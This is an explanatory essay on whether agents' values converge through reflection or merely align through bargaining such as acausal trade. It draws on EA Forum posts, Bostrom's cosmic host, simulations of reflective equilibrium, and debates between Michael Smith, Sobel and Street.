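# Convergence of values through reflection, and how it differs from acausal trade

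## Whether agreement comes from shared values or from a bargain

Convergence of values through reflection is the idea that agents who start out wanting different things would come to want the same things if they thought long enough, and well enough, about what to want. An agent here is anything that wants things and acts to get them, whether a person or a civilisation. Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, in which each acts partly for the other because it predicts that the other does likewise. The two can look alike from the outside. Suppose one society starts out valuing only paperclips and another only staples, and an observer who returns after a few thousand years finds each of them making both.

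The two societies might now make both products for several reasons. They may have changed their minds. The staple-makers could have asked themselves why staples mattered to them, found no reason that didn't apply equally to paperclips, and come to want both, while the paperclip-makers went through something similar. Or they may have struck a bargain without changing their minds. The staple-makers would still not care whether any paperclips exist, but they would make some because the paperclip-makers make staples in return. Each product might also help in making the other, if staples hold shut the boxes in which the paperclip-makers store their paperclips and paperclips keep the staple-makers' accounts in order. Finally, the staple-makers may be conforming, making paperclips only because everyone around them looks down on those who don't.

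These stories differ in each society's terminal values, the things it wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. Paperclips are a terminal value for the paperclip-makers at the outset. If they use staples to close boxes, staples are merely useful to them, and they would switch to a good glue. If they have struck a bargain, they accept staples only to get something in return. A real change of mind gives them a new terminal value. Conformity is harder to classify. A generation that makes paperclips under social pressure may raise children who love paperclips, and then terminal values have changed, although nobody reasoned their way to the new ones.

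It may seem odd that a society which cares about nothing except paperclips would ever agree to make staples, so a little arithmetic is useful here. Suppose the paperclip-makers own 100 coils of thin wire, and each coil yields either one box of paperclips or ten boxes of staples. The staple-makers own 100 coils of thick wire, and each of theirs yields ten boxes of paperclips or one of staples. If each society ignores the other, the world ends up with 100 boxes of each product. If each gives half its wire to the other's product, the world ends up with 550 boxes of each. Both societies are 450 boxes better off by their own lights, and that difference is what economists call the gains from trade. Neither has come to care about the other's product. (A complete swap would do better still, at 1,000 boxes of each, and then each society would spend all its time making the thing it does not value.)

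An agent's starting values are the terminal values it has before it reflects. One society starts out valuing paperclips, and the other values staples. An agent reflects by examining and revising these values in light of facts, arguments and its own standards for revising them. Its reflected values are the ones it would hold after reflecting as long and as well as it would endorse, and some writers call these its "extrapolated volition". The two societies converge if their starting values differ but their reflected values are the same or nearly the same. They might not converge, since the staple-makers could think for a million years, correct every factual mistake, answer every argument, and still want staples. The observer sees only what the factories produce, which may not match anyone's reflected values, because a society may act on values it would abandon if it thought harder.

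### An exchange on the EA Forum

The question came up in nearly these terms in March 2024 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. On 15 March, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt posted *Moral ~realism*, which he had largely written two years earlier, as part of the forum's *Draft Amnesty Week (2024)*, when users could publish rough or incomplete posts. Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) includes it among readings on whether there is moral truth and what to do if there is none. The paperclip and staple societies come from this post, though Cotton-Barratt uses them to ask a different question, namely how much of morality any society would derive whatever it ultimately wanted.

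In the post, Cotton-Barratt defends what he calls the convergent morality thesis, which holds that the extrapolated volitions of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds approximately coincide, both with each other and with what humans would end up thinking good. The second condition makes the thesis much stronger, because paperclip-makers and staple-makers would have to agree with humans as well as with each other. He doesn't specify how large a fraction counts as non-tiny or how close counts as approximate.

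Cotton-Barratt describes the thesis as something like an empirical analogue of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants or thinks. Someone who rejects moral realism can still predict that reflective minds would agree, just as they might predict that distant civilisations would all invent the wheel. He gives the thesis a probability of around 75%, up from 60% in his original draft, and says the number doesn't feel robust.

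He sees two ways it could come true. In what he calls the straightforward case, minds with different starting points converge by reflecting. His evidence is that people seem able to make moral progress through reflection, in the sense that they reach answers, backed by arguments, that would have persuaded their former selves. He also expects to move towards the views of clever people who have thought about a topic for a long time more often than they would move towards his. And when he imagines giving someone control of the universe, he cares more about whether they would put serious effort into working out the right thing to do than about their current moral views. In the case he calls convoluted, minds converge through acausal trade or a relative of it, evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent cooperates with distant strangers because its own choice is evidence of how similar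 reasoners choose. Many minds might reach some grand bargain this way and end up at "a shared notion of what they're aiming for". He admits that he does not understand the mechanisms well enough to be confident, but he thinks the possibility is realistic.

In comments that the Forum gathers under *All of Tom_Davidson's Comments + Replies*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, said of the bargain, "This isn't convergence." People who strike a win-win deal have not converged, and if everyone had converged, there would be no need for acausal trade. He was more tentative about the straightforward case. The observations about people suggested to him that humans share some moral assumptions and some methods for making progress, but not that the overlap is strong enough for convergence. He added that conformism could also explain the overlap, in which case he would not expect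 to agree with societies he had never interacted with. This last point is a good one because it separates conformity, which requires contact, from the other explanations. Without any contact, reflection could in principle lead strangers to the same values, and an acausal bargain could lead them to the same behaviour.

Cotton-Barratt's own numbers suggest that the objection about bargains affects how likely convergence is. Elsewhere in the post, he supposes that human moral intuitions first developed to serve making more humans and that reflection is now leaving that purpose behind. On that supposition, he gives 40% to each human ending up with significantly different reflected values, 15% to many humans agreeing for reasons peculiar to humans, and 45% to agreement that includes at least some alien minds. Only the last outcome fits the convergent morality thesis as he states it, and its probability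 is 30 points short of 75%. He does not reconcile the figures, and the gap may mean nothing, since he offers them as what he might say if forced to give numbers. But one natural way to close the gap is to count the convoluted route, in which minds whose reflected values differ still arrive at a common aim by bargaining. Anyone who sides with Davidson would have to subtract the probability of that route.

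Replying to Davidson, Cotton-Barratt agreed that straightforward acausal trade between people who understand their own values is definitely not convergence. If the staple-makers already know that they want only staples, a deal with the paperclip-makers changes what they do but not what they want. But he suggested that agents who are still working out their values might have a further reason to converge, if they observed "the host" and let what they saw enter into their reflection. The host is the cosmic host, the name that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave, in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), to whatever entity or entities have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale of existence. Bostrom thinks that there probably is one. A society that is still reflecting might learn or infer what much more advanced minds had settled on, and treat this as a reason to want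 something different itself.

Cotton-Barratt went further in a parenthesis, saying he was not totally sure there is a clean line between convergence and trade. He gave no argument for this, and the suggestion about the host does not provide one. If the staple-makers look at what other minds want, think it over, and come to care about paperclips for their own sake, they have converged with the paperclip-makers. Observation was one of the inputs to their reflection, as a book or a conversation might have been. They may have been studying the others in order to strike a deal, but their terminal values have still changed. To show that the line is unclear, one would need a case in which it is unclear whether the staple-makers want paperclips for their own sake. Such cases may exist, but they need a separate argument.

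### Bostrom's two routes to cohesion

Bostrom draws the same division more sharply and on a much larger scale. He asks what could lead the members of a cosmic host to act together. He imagines a spectrum that runs from members working against each other, through members going their separate ways, to a fully unified host. Some conceivable hosts, such as the greatest being of certain theologies, are unified by definition. Any other host would need something to unify it, and Bostrom offers two kinds of cause.

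He calls one of them ontogenetic convergence, after the biological term for the development of an individual organism. The members come to have the same preferences, or mostly compatible ones, because common factors shaped their development. He lists several ways this might happen. Sufficiently enlightened individuals may converge on a universal set of preferences, either by necessity or as a strong tendency, as some thinkers have held. Technologically advanced societies, with AI advisers and reliable means of redesigning themselves, may gradually come to share a set of values. He considers the limited convergence of human societies so far only weak evidence against this, since profound changes in their material and technological circumstances lie ahead. Or, for all anyone now knows, civilisations that fail to give their AI systems the goals they intended may nearly all fail in the same way,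 so that the resulting AIs have the same goals.

Only some of these cases are convergence through reflection. The enlightened individuals fit well enough. The self-redesigning societies fit only if they change their values because they find reasons to, rather than because of political pressures. The AIs do not fit, because they would share their values from the start, as if the same accident had founded both stationery societies and each had always wanted paperclips. An observer who found many advanced minds with the same preferences therefore could not conclude that they had converged through reflection, even after ruling out a bargain.

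Agreement can also come from coordination among members whose preferences may be quite different. Members that meet can develop norms much as people do, while those that never meet can model one another's choices and base their own on what they expect the others to do. Bostrom also describes a more limited kind of agreement. Two countries at war may both want an arbitrator strong enough to force an end to the fighting. Each still wants what it was fighting for, but both favour the same norm. So a norm that every member of a host supports would be only weak evidence of what the members want for their own sake.

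Bostrom introduces coordination with the word "alternatively", which puts him close to Davidson in treating bargains as what can hold a host together when its members' preferences differ. One host could still involve both routes, with some members sharing values because they developed alike and the rest bargaining with them as outsiders. Cotton-Barratt's suggestion about observation doesn't fit neatly into either route, because an agent might start modeling distant minds in the hope of trading with them and end up wanting something new because of what it found.

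The largest question the exchange leaves open is whether reflection would bring different starting values together at all. Cotton-Barratt's evidence on this comes from a single species. If reflection would bring them only partly together, it matters whether learning what other minds want could move an agent further toward shared values or would only help it bargain better. The observer of the two societies can still see only factories that make paperclips and staples. Could anything in the societies' history, or in what they would do under other circumstances, show whether they had come to want the same things or had only agreed to make them?

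## What it means for values to converge under reflection

Reflection is easier to reason about as a process with inputs and an output. The inputs are an agent's starting values, *v*, its procedure for revising them, *p*, and its history, *h*. The history includes every fact, case and argument the agent meets, their order, and any arbitrary choices it makes where the procedure leaves several options open. The output, R(*v*, *p*, *h*), is the agent's reflected values. Two agents can therefore reach different reflected values because they started with different values, revised them differently, or had different histories. Whether rationality permits only one procedure is a separate dispute, so for now *p* may vary from agent to agent.

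The procedure also needs a stopping point, which depends on how much reflection the agent would endorse. Some agents would endorse little. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that people may accept only reflection that is guaranteed to preserve a belief they began with, such as a religious view or an overriding concern for the environment. Their reflected values will then include that belief, however good the arguments they refused to consider.

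The best-known candidate for *p* is reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this method as working back and forth between judgments about particular cases, the principles we believe govern them, and the theoretical considerations that bear on both, revising any of them where necessary until they fit together. For example, someone who believes that one should always maximise average well-being may hear an argument that eugenics would do so, yet judge eugenics plainly wrong. They must then revise either the principle or the judgment. According to the encyclopedia, John Rawls, who named the method, offered it as a remedy for distorted or irregular moral judgments.

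"Reflective equilibrium" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. According to *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, philosophers usually mean a temporary state of coherence that new considerations may upset, while many writers on the site mean a final, stable state that an agent reaches after considering, for example, all possible moral arguments. Reflected values are closer to the final state, except that the agent decides by its own standards how much reflection is enough.

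### One agent and several

An agent converges with itself if, starting from *v* and reflecting by its own procedure, it would reach the same reflected values in every history it might have had. Several agents are bound to converge with each other if each converges with itself and they all reach the same reflected values.

Convergence between agents can't be guaranteed without convergence within each agent. If a staple-maker could end up wanting either staples or paperclips, depending on which argument it hears first, then two staple-makers with identical starting values would agree in the end only by luck. Convergence within each agent is not sufficient, though, because every possible history might lead the staple-makers back to staples and the paperclip-makers back to paperclips. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath called these two kinds of convergence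 interpersonal and intrapersonal, respectively. They gave different starting points as one reason why people who each reach an equilibrium may not reach the same one. They also suggested that one might hold this against the method, on the grounds that a good method should bring rational people who follow it impeccably closer together over time.

The definition of convergence also allows reflected values to be nearly the same, which requires some measure of distance. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number measures how far apart two agents' values are, and that each round of reflection multiplies it by 0.8. After ten rounds, about a tenth of the original distance is left. If each round multiplies it by 1.1 instead, the distance grows to about 2.6 times the original. Even when reflection brings values closer, new experiences may keep them from converging. If each round multiplies the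 distance by 0.8 but new experiences then add 0.1 to it, the distance settles at 0.5, wherever it began. Two agents who started 5 apart would move much closer together, while two who started 0.2 apart would move further apart.

### Path dependence

Reflection is path-dependent when its result depends on its history as well as on the starting values and the procedure. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, think that Kelly and McGrath overlooked this. They agree that convergence within each agent is necessary but not sufficient, but they argue that people can reach different results even from the same starting point. When a principle clashes with an intuition about a case, an agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, replace the principle, or apply the principle more strictly or more loosely. The method of reflective equilibrium permits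 all of these responses and has no rule for choosing among them.

Their model shows how this can happen. A case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central example and a tolerance for departures from it. To adapt this to the stationery societies, suppose that two paperclip-makers value the plain steel paperclip and anything that differs from it in at most one of four features: whether it is steel, whether it is a single piece, whether it comes off the paper without leaving a mark, and whether it is coloured. They then come across a coloured plastic paperclip. Their principle rejects it because it differs in two features, but both feel strongly that it is worth making. Each makes the smallest change to its central example that will admit the new case. One switches to the plain plastic paperclip, and the other to the coloured steel paperclip. Although they started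 with the same values and revised them in the same way in response to the same intuition, the first now values plain plastic clips with a hinge and rejects coloured steel bulldog clips, while the second does the reverse.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents who reflect separately and never communicate. Every agent in the model is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. When the agents started with different principles, they reached, on average, close to the maximum of ten different equilibria. A shared starting principle helped, but the agents still diverged. They diverged more when more of the cases came with intuitions, because each clash between an intuition and a principle is another chance to choose differently. The agents converged well when they shared a starting principle, habits of revision, a ranking of which features matter most, the number of intuitions and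 the order in which they considered the cases. In some simulations, intuitions clustered around one key feature, as they might if there were a real pattern to find. This clustering reduced the number of equilibria only when roughly a tenth of the cases or fewer came with intuitions.

Part of the dispute with Kelly and McGrath is over what "convergence" means. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count an agent as converged if it reaches an equilibrium on the one path it takes. If convergence within an agent instead requires every path it might have taken to lead to the same equilibrium, then two agents who start alike and reach different equilibria show that neither was bound to converge even with itself. On that definition, the simulations do not refute the necessary condition, but they suggest that agents will rarely meet it.

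Baumgaertner and Lassiter also argue that real people are unlikely to do better than the simulated ones, because the model's simplifications make success easier. This is convincing about reaching some equilibrium, but less so about reaching the same one. A simulated agent can never reverse its verdict on a case, so it is guaranteed to finish, but every early verdict constrains all the later ones. Real people can reverse their verdicts and talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who talked would agree faster and more reliably. They mention legal precedent as one way earlier decisions keep later ones in line, though agreement produced that way may come as much from conformity as from reflection.

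### A model in which agents see everything at once

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a model with less room for path dependence. An agent has a set of commitments, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory meant to account for them. It can see all the relevant sentences and the arguments that connect them from the beginning. It revises the theory and the commitments in turn so as to raise a score:

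Z = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the commitments fit what the theory implies, systematicity measures how much the theory implies from few principles, and faithfulness measures how close the commitments stay to the initial ones. Suppose an agent believes that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, that a bystander may not push a man in front of it to save five, and that a judge may not frame an innocent person to save five hostages. The principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone implies the last two beliefs but contradicts the first. With these weights, the agent adopts the principle and stops believing that the bystander may divert the trolley.

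For the main experiment, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each linking seven sentences, and gave each set two random collections of starting commitments. Only about half of the 26,000 starting points led to what the study counts as a full equilibrium, in which no other state scores higher and the theory implies exactly what the agent is committed to. Of those that did, 77% led to only one equilibrium. When each of a set's two starting points led to only one equilibrium, the two equilibria were identical in 27% of cases.

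Many of the other pairs still came closer together. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% to 31%, and average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical. But 17% of the pairs that were compatible at the start ended up incompatible.

A second experiment tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments in each of 30 sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. So reflection eliminated most of the combinations. But for every sentence in every set of arguments, some equilibrium included it and another included its negation. An agent with the right starting commitments could therefore keep any single belief, though perhaps not along with its other beliefs.

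Freivogel also repeated the experiments with different weights:

| Weights (account / systematicity / faithfulness) | One starting point leads to a single end point | Two starting points lead to the same end point | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median number of end points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
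| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

Agents reach fewer distinct end points when systematicity counts for more, and pairs meet less often when faithfulness counts for more. The two effects can't be separated cleanly with only five settings whose weights must add up to one. Both make sense, though, because few theories are simple and also imply a great deal, and an agent that insists on staying close to its starting commitments will tend to remain where it was. How much agents converge thus depends partly on how much they care about simplicity and about loyalty to their old views. Both agents in each of Freivogel's pairs used the same weights and accepted the same arguments, which real agents might not do.

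Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium promotes agreement without producing a single answer, and that we should accept more than one equilibrium as justified. However, seven sentences are very few for a moral outlook, and a larger set would create more ties for agents to break arbitrarily. The sentences also have no content. If some moral claims are true and careful thinkers tend to discover them, neither simulation could show it, except perhaps crudely, through Baumgaertner and Lassiter's clustered intuitions. Both simulations also model what agents accept, which may differ from what they want.

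### Who converges, how closely, and on what

Claims of convergence differ in how many minds they cover. Owen Cotton-Barratt's claim covers some non-tiny fraction of all possible minds. Forethought's essay considers three possibilities under good conditions: almost no beings with different preferences converge; humans generally converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs; or a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. Many people hold the human-only view, but the essay finds it less plausible than the other two. The preferences that humans share are too coarse to lead everyone to exactly the same view, so convergence among humans would need another cause, such as one view having much better arguments than its rivals. But good arguments might persuade aliens and AIs too.

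Whether two people's values count as having converged depends on how exact a match one requires. Even if both come to accept classical utilitarianism, which says the best world has the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, they may disagree about what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and which brains or other physical structures produce it most efficiently. Forethought calls such open questions "free parameters". Today the disagreement would hardly matter, since both would want to cure the same diseases. But if technology let them fill galaxies with whatever each thinks best, each might regard the other's ideal world as mostly wasted. Agents with similar principles can therefore act very differently once they have enough power. The essay also describes reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which case the similarity of two agents' values now would tell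 us little about how similar they will end up.

Forethought asks for "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if they arrive at a correct understanding of what makes the future good, and motivational if this understanding moves them significantly to pursue the good. Accuracy is a separate condition because everyone could converge on a mistake. If there are no moral truths independent of what anyone wants, accuracy has to mean something else, such as agreement with the preferences of an idealised version of oneself. Forethought considers convergence that meets all three conditions unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. It takes a partial version more seriously, in which a minority with perhaps as little as a millionth of the power comes to understand the good and is moved to pursue it, then bargains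 with the rest.

The motivational part depends on the distinction between wanting to do good *de dicto* and *de re*. Suppose Alice gives to the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she wants to do good *de dicto*, she wants to do whatever is best, and would stop giving if she learned that something else was better. If she wants to do good *de re*, she wants to do the particular thing she takes to be best, and would carry on regardless. Forethought requires motivation *de dicto*, because someone motivated only *de re* has no reason to change course when reflection changes their view of what is best. For example, you may suspect that years of ethical thought would persuade you to spend the money for your partner's birthday present on strangers, and still buy the present. Since values are what an agent wants, two people who come to agree about what is best have converged only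 if the agreement also changes what they want.

### When the same words express different wants

Agents may also seem to have converged when they haven't. Bostrom imagines that all the existing superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, have the preference "I want high reward", and that humans are about to build another. It might do the existing ones little good if the new one also wanted high reward for itself, and they might rather it wanted *them* to get high reward. The preference "I want high reward" is indexical, meaning that it refers to its holder, so each agent that has it wants something different.

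A simple test of convergence is to describe whole worlds without using the word "I" and ask each agent to rank them. Suppose two of these AIs have ten units of reward to divide. AI A puts the world in which A gets all ten at the top of its list, and AI B puts that world at the bottom. Their values differ sharply, even though their goals are written identically. If reflection led both to want as much reward as possible for everyone who can receive it, they would rank the worlds in the same order, and their values would have converged.

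Much of what people want is indexical in this way. As Forethought notes, people want to avoid starving much more than they want people in general to avoid it. The wish to do whatever is best can also be indexical. If moral realism is true, two agents with this wish want the same thing from the start, and reflection only has to correct their beliefs about what it is. But if "best" means whatever the speaker would prefer after reflection, each agent wants the world to match its own reflected preferences, and these may conflict. The agents would then be in much the same position as the two AIs, although they might take longer to notice the conflict.

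### Why an agent would refine its values at all

An agent might have no reason to start reflecting on its values. Decision theory usually takes those values as fixed and is about how the agent should act on them. But London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that under certain conditions an agent should expect to gain by working out its values in more detail before acting on them.

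Suppose an agent rates sharing an orange with someone at 10, without having thought about how to share it. It expects that, on reflection, it would rate one of the two ways of sharing at 14 and the other at 6, but it doesn't yet know which is which. If it agrees to share without further thought, it may get either, for an average of 10. If it thinks first, it can choose the one worth 14, even though the average of the two is still 10. Thinking first helps in general because the expected value of the better of two uncertain options is higher than the expected value of their average.

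The result assumes that the agent is uncertain about what it will find and can choose between the options it uncovers. It also assumes that the agent's present rating of an option equals the rating it expects to give after reflecting, averaged over everything it might discover. If reflection involves some loss and each round brings a smaller gain than the one before, London and Mohseni show that the agent should continue only while the next round's expected gain is at least as large as its loss. With expected gains of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 from successive rounds, and a loss of 0.75 per round, the agent should stop after three rounds, for an expected net gain of 4.75. If the first round's expected gain is smaller than its loss, the agent should act on the values it already has.

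Agents who refine their values won't necessarily agree. In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first they seem to want the same thing, so any division looks like a gain for one and a loss for the other. When they think harder, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker that she wants the rind. Reflection has revealed a difference between their values, and this difference lets them make a bargain that satisfies both.

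London and Mohseni also limit their results to commitments that an agent already endorses and can make more precise. This excludes the case that matters most for convergence, in which reflection changes what the agent values. A staple-maker may predict that if it thinks long enough, it will come to love paperclips. It would therefore expect to rate a paperclip factory far more highly later than it does now, which violates the condition that present and expected future ratings be equal. The theorem gives this staple-maker no reason to start thinking, and its present values give it a reason not to, since a society that loved paperclips would make fewer staples.

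## Whether reason alone would lead agents to the same values

An agent that wants only to make staples would not want reflection to make it value paperclips instead. Some philosophers think this attitude is a mistake. In their view, certain values follow from reason alone, so an agent indifferent to them has made a mistake similar to an error in arithmetic. Reflection would correct it whatever values the agent started with and whichever arguments it heard first.

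### What having a reason might presuppose

The philosopher Michael Smith made an influential argument of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the problem in Smith's title as how to reconcile the beliefs that moral statements are objective and that they motivate us, given that motivation comes from each person's own desires. If "stealing is wrong" states a fact that is the same for everyone, it is puzzling that believing it should change what anyone wants to do.

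Smith's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason. Suppose a hungry walker eats a poisonous mushroom that he believes is edible. His hunger and his belief explain why he ate it, but nothing justified eating it. Smith calls the considerations that justify an action normative reasons, and his argument about them runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a normative reason to do something if a fully rational version of that agent would want it to.
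2. People who disagree about whether there is a reason to do something are disagreeing about a single subject, and a reason cannot rest on an arbitrary fact about what someone happens to want.
3. Neither of these things could be true if fully rational agents wanted different things in the same circumstances.
4. So there are normative reasons only if all fully rational agents would want the same things in the same circumstances.

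A fully rational agent, in this sense, has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagines its options vividly, is not depressed or otherwise disturbed, and has desires that form a coherent and unified whole. These conditions don't require the agent to want any particular thing. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that anyone could guarantee convergence by refusing to call an agent rational until it wanted the approved things, and that Smith's claim is interesting because he doesn't do this. The claim also covers every possible agent. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, they would all agree, but Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says their agreement would be an accident, since other possible beings would want something else.

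An obvious objection is that rational people have different tastes. Smith replies that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a bar with good wine. Sobel thinks this reply is clever, but he uses the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals to show how much it demands. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but he would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Smith therefore needs all fully rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and to share all their ideals. That requirement covers much more than moral ideals. Some people want to dress fashionably even in a future where they no longer care how they look, though they don't think other people are irrational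 for feeling otherwise. The staple-makers raise the same difficulty. If their preference for staples is a taste, they should be content to make paperclips once they like paperclips better, but if it is an ideal, they will want to prevent that change.

### Sobel's objections and Smith's retreat

Sobel rejects both halves of the second premise, at least as support for convergence. He defends a view named after David Hume, on which an agent's reasons depend on what that agent would want after deliberating properly, and different agents may end up wanting different things. Smith worried that on such a view, people who argue about reasons would be talking past each other, each meaning "reason for me". But two people can argue about whether a third, say Anna, has a reason to change jobs. Both are making claims about what Anna would want if she deliberated properly, and one of them may be wrong.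 Giving up reasons that apply to every rational agent as such is a real loss for the Humean, but people can still disagree about reasons.

On arbitrariness, Sobel gives the example of someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. This person has a reason to choose chocolate, although they could be perfectly rational without that preference. If a rationally optional desire can create this reason, it is unclear why such desires could not create all our other reasons. Smith's premise also has a strange consequence for an agent that deliberates flawlessly and then learns that another rational being has ended up with different desires. By Smith's original argument, the agent now has no normative reasons at all, not even a reason to avoid pain. Sobel suggests a milder version, on which each reason requires agreement only about the corresponding desire. He doesn't accept that version either,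 but it would let agents disagree about some things without losing every reason.

A rationalist can answer that convergence is needed only for moral reasons, which are supposed to hold for people whatever they want, and not for tastes such as a liking for ice cream. Noordhof (1999), in *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*, quotes Smith's argument for tying moral requirements to rationality. Smith argues that moral requirements apply to rational agents as such, and that we expect agents to do what morality requires of them, so being rational must be enough to ground the expectation. The argument depends on what "expect" means. Parents may expect a teenager home by ten in the sense of demanding it, while predicting that he will be late. If we only demand that rational agents behave morally, nothing follows about what they would want.

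Smith has since conceded that he was wrong to require convergence where non-moral reasons are concerned, and that different ideal agents may live in very different ways. He also thinks his original case for expecting convergence fails. He had supposed that as moral argument improved people's beliefs about what is desirable, their desires would follow, until ideal reasoners agreed about both. He credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with the objection that moral argument is only as good as the premises people bring to it.

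Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfying grounds to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that morality is a matter of principles people could justify to one another. If only one of them is an ideal reasoner, the other must have made a mistake. But Smith had defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would agree in wanting, so he can't identify the ideal reasoner by checking whose premises about the desirable are true. In the book he had tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never managed to define either fault without assuming which conclusions were correct.

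It is also unclear what these agents were supposed to agree on. According to Sobel, Smith meant that their desires would be the same when each agent described them in the first person. Rational agents who each wanted only their own pleasure would have converged in this sense. But because this desire is indexical, each would want something different, like the AIs that each want high reward for themselves. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, finds the same ambiguity in *The Moral Problem*. Howard proposes to keep the first-person element, so that ideal agents converge on aims that refer to their holders. This would allow for the special reasons that parents have towards their own children. It may be the best way to rescue the book's account of reasons, but agents who agreed in this way could still have strong motives to compete or trade.

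### Smith's newer argument from what an agent is

Smith has replaced the failed argument with one that tries to assume nothing about morality. He starts from the idea that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite lives off its host, so it can be a better or worse parasite. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them, so it can likewise be a better or worse agent. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were different.

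An agent may fail to get what it wants because its earlier self undermines a later self with conflicting desires, or because other agents interfere. Someone with a Humean view of reasons can imagine an ideal world in which neither problem arises. But in nearby worlds where desires do clash, these agents have no reason of their own to hold back, so they interfere with each other.

Smith proposes that we instead count it as a rational failing to lack either of two desires. The first is that all agents be able to satisfy their desires and find out how to do so. The second is not to interfere with anyone doing this, unless that person would be interfering with others. He also assumes that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents. If one of them loses the desire not to interfere, it can recognise this as a failing and use self-control to hold back anyway. Ideal agents on this theory do what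 they have reason to do more robustly than ideal agents on the Humean theory. Since the two theories are equally economical, Smith thinks this robustness favours his.

If this is right, every ideal agent shares at least these two desires, whatever else it wants. The staple-makers would still want staples, but they would also want the paperclip-makers to be able to pursue paperclips. This is much less than the full agreement that *The Moral Problem* called for. Smith accepts that the content and relative strength of the two desires remain vague, and that societies may have to settle some of the details by adopting rules. The desire not to interfere is also partly indexical, since each agent wants not to interfere itself. A staple-maker that could prevent two acts of interference by committing one might therefore rank the outcomes differently from an onlooker.

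A powerful staple-maker might ask why it should care about being a good specimen of an agent. It knows that melting down the paperclip factories would make it a worse one by Smith's standard, but it would have more staples. Smith can reply that it would be open to criticism whether or not it cared, just like someone who doesn't mind believing a contradiction. However, believing a contradiction prevents a person from being right about the subject of their beliefs, while ruthlessness may get the staple-maker exactly what it wants. The dispute is about whether robustness across many agents shows what reasons there are, or only describes a world that would be convenient for everyone. Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one available.

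### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Sharon Street denies that reasoning by itself commits anyone to particular values. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she defends what she calls a "practical standpoint" view, on which an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the values the agent already holds. The hardest case for her view is Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, his desires never conflict, and he has thought through everything that follows from them. Street accepts that such a person would have reason to torture people.

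The Caligula of the example is hypothetical, and the historical one was presumably much less consistent. The challenge for the rationalist is to identify the step at which the hypothetical Caligula's reasoning goes wrong. Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard have tried to do this by arguing, in outline, that whoever values anything must also value their own capacity to choose what to value, and that consistency then requires them to value the same capacity in everyone else. Caligula can grant that his capacity matters to him and that his victims' capacities matter to them. Showing that theirs must also matter to him requires a further premise, which is very close to the conclusion. On Smith's newer argument, Caligula is at fault for lacking the desire not to interfere, but we still need to explain why a secure tyrant must count that as a fault.

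Another objection to Street is that people with strange but coherent values seem reasonable only because we have imagined them in the wrong way. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains as most of us do, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a milder pain on any other day. Most people find this plainly irrational, which suggests that some desires are mistaken even when they are coherent. Street argued that this impression weakens once we imagine the man in detail. If he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes, he may not really suffer, like a monk who has detached himself from the pain of hot coals.

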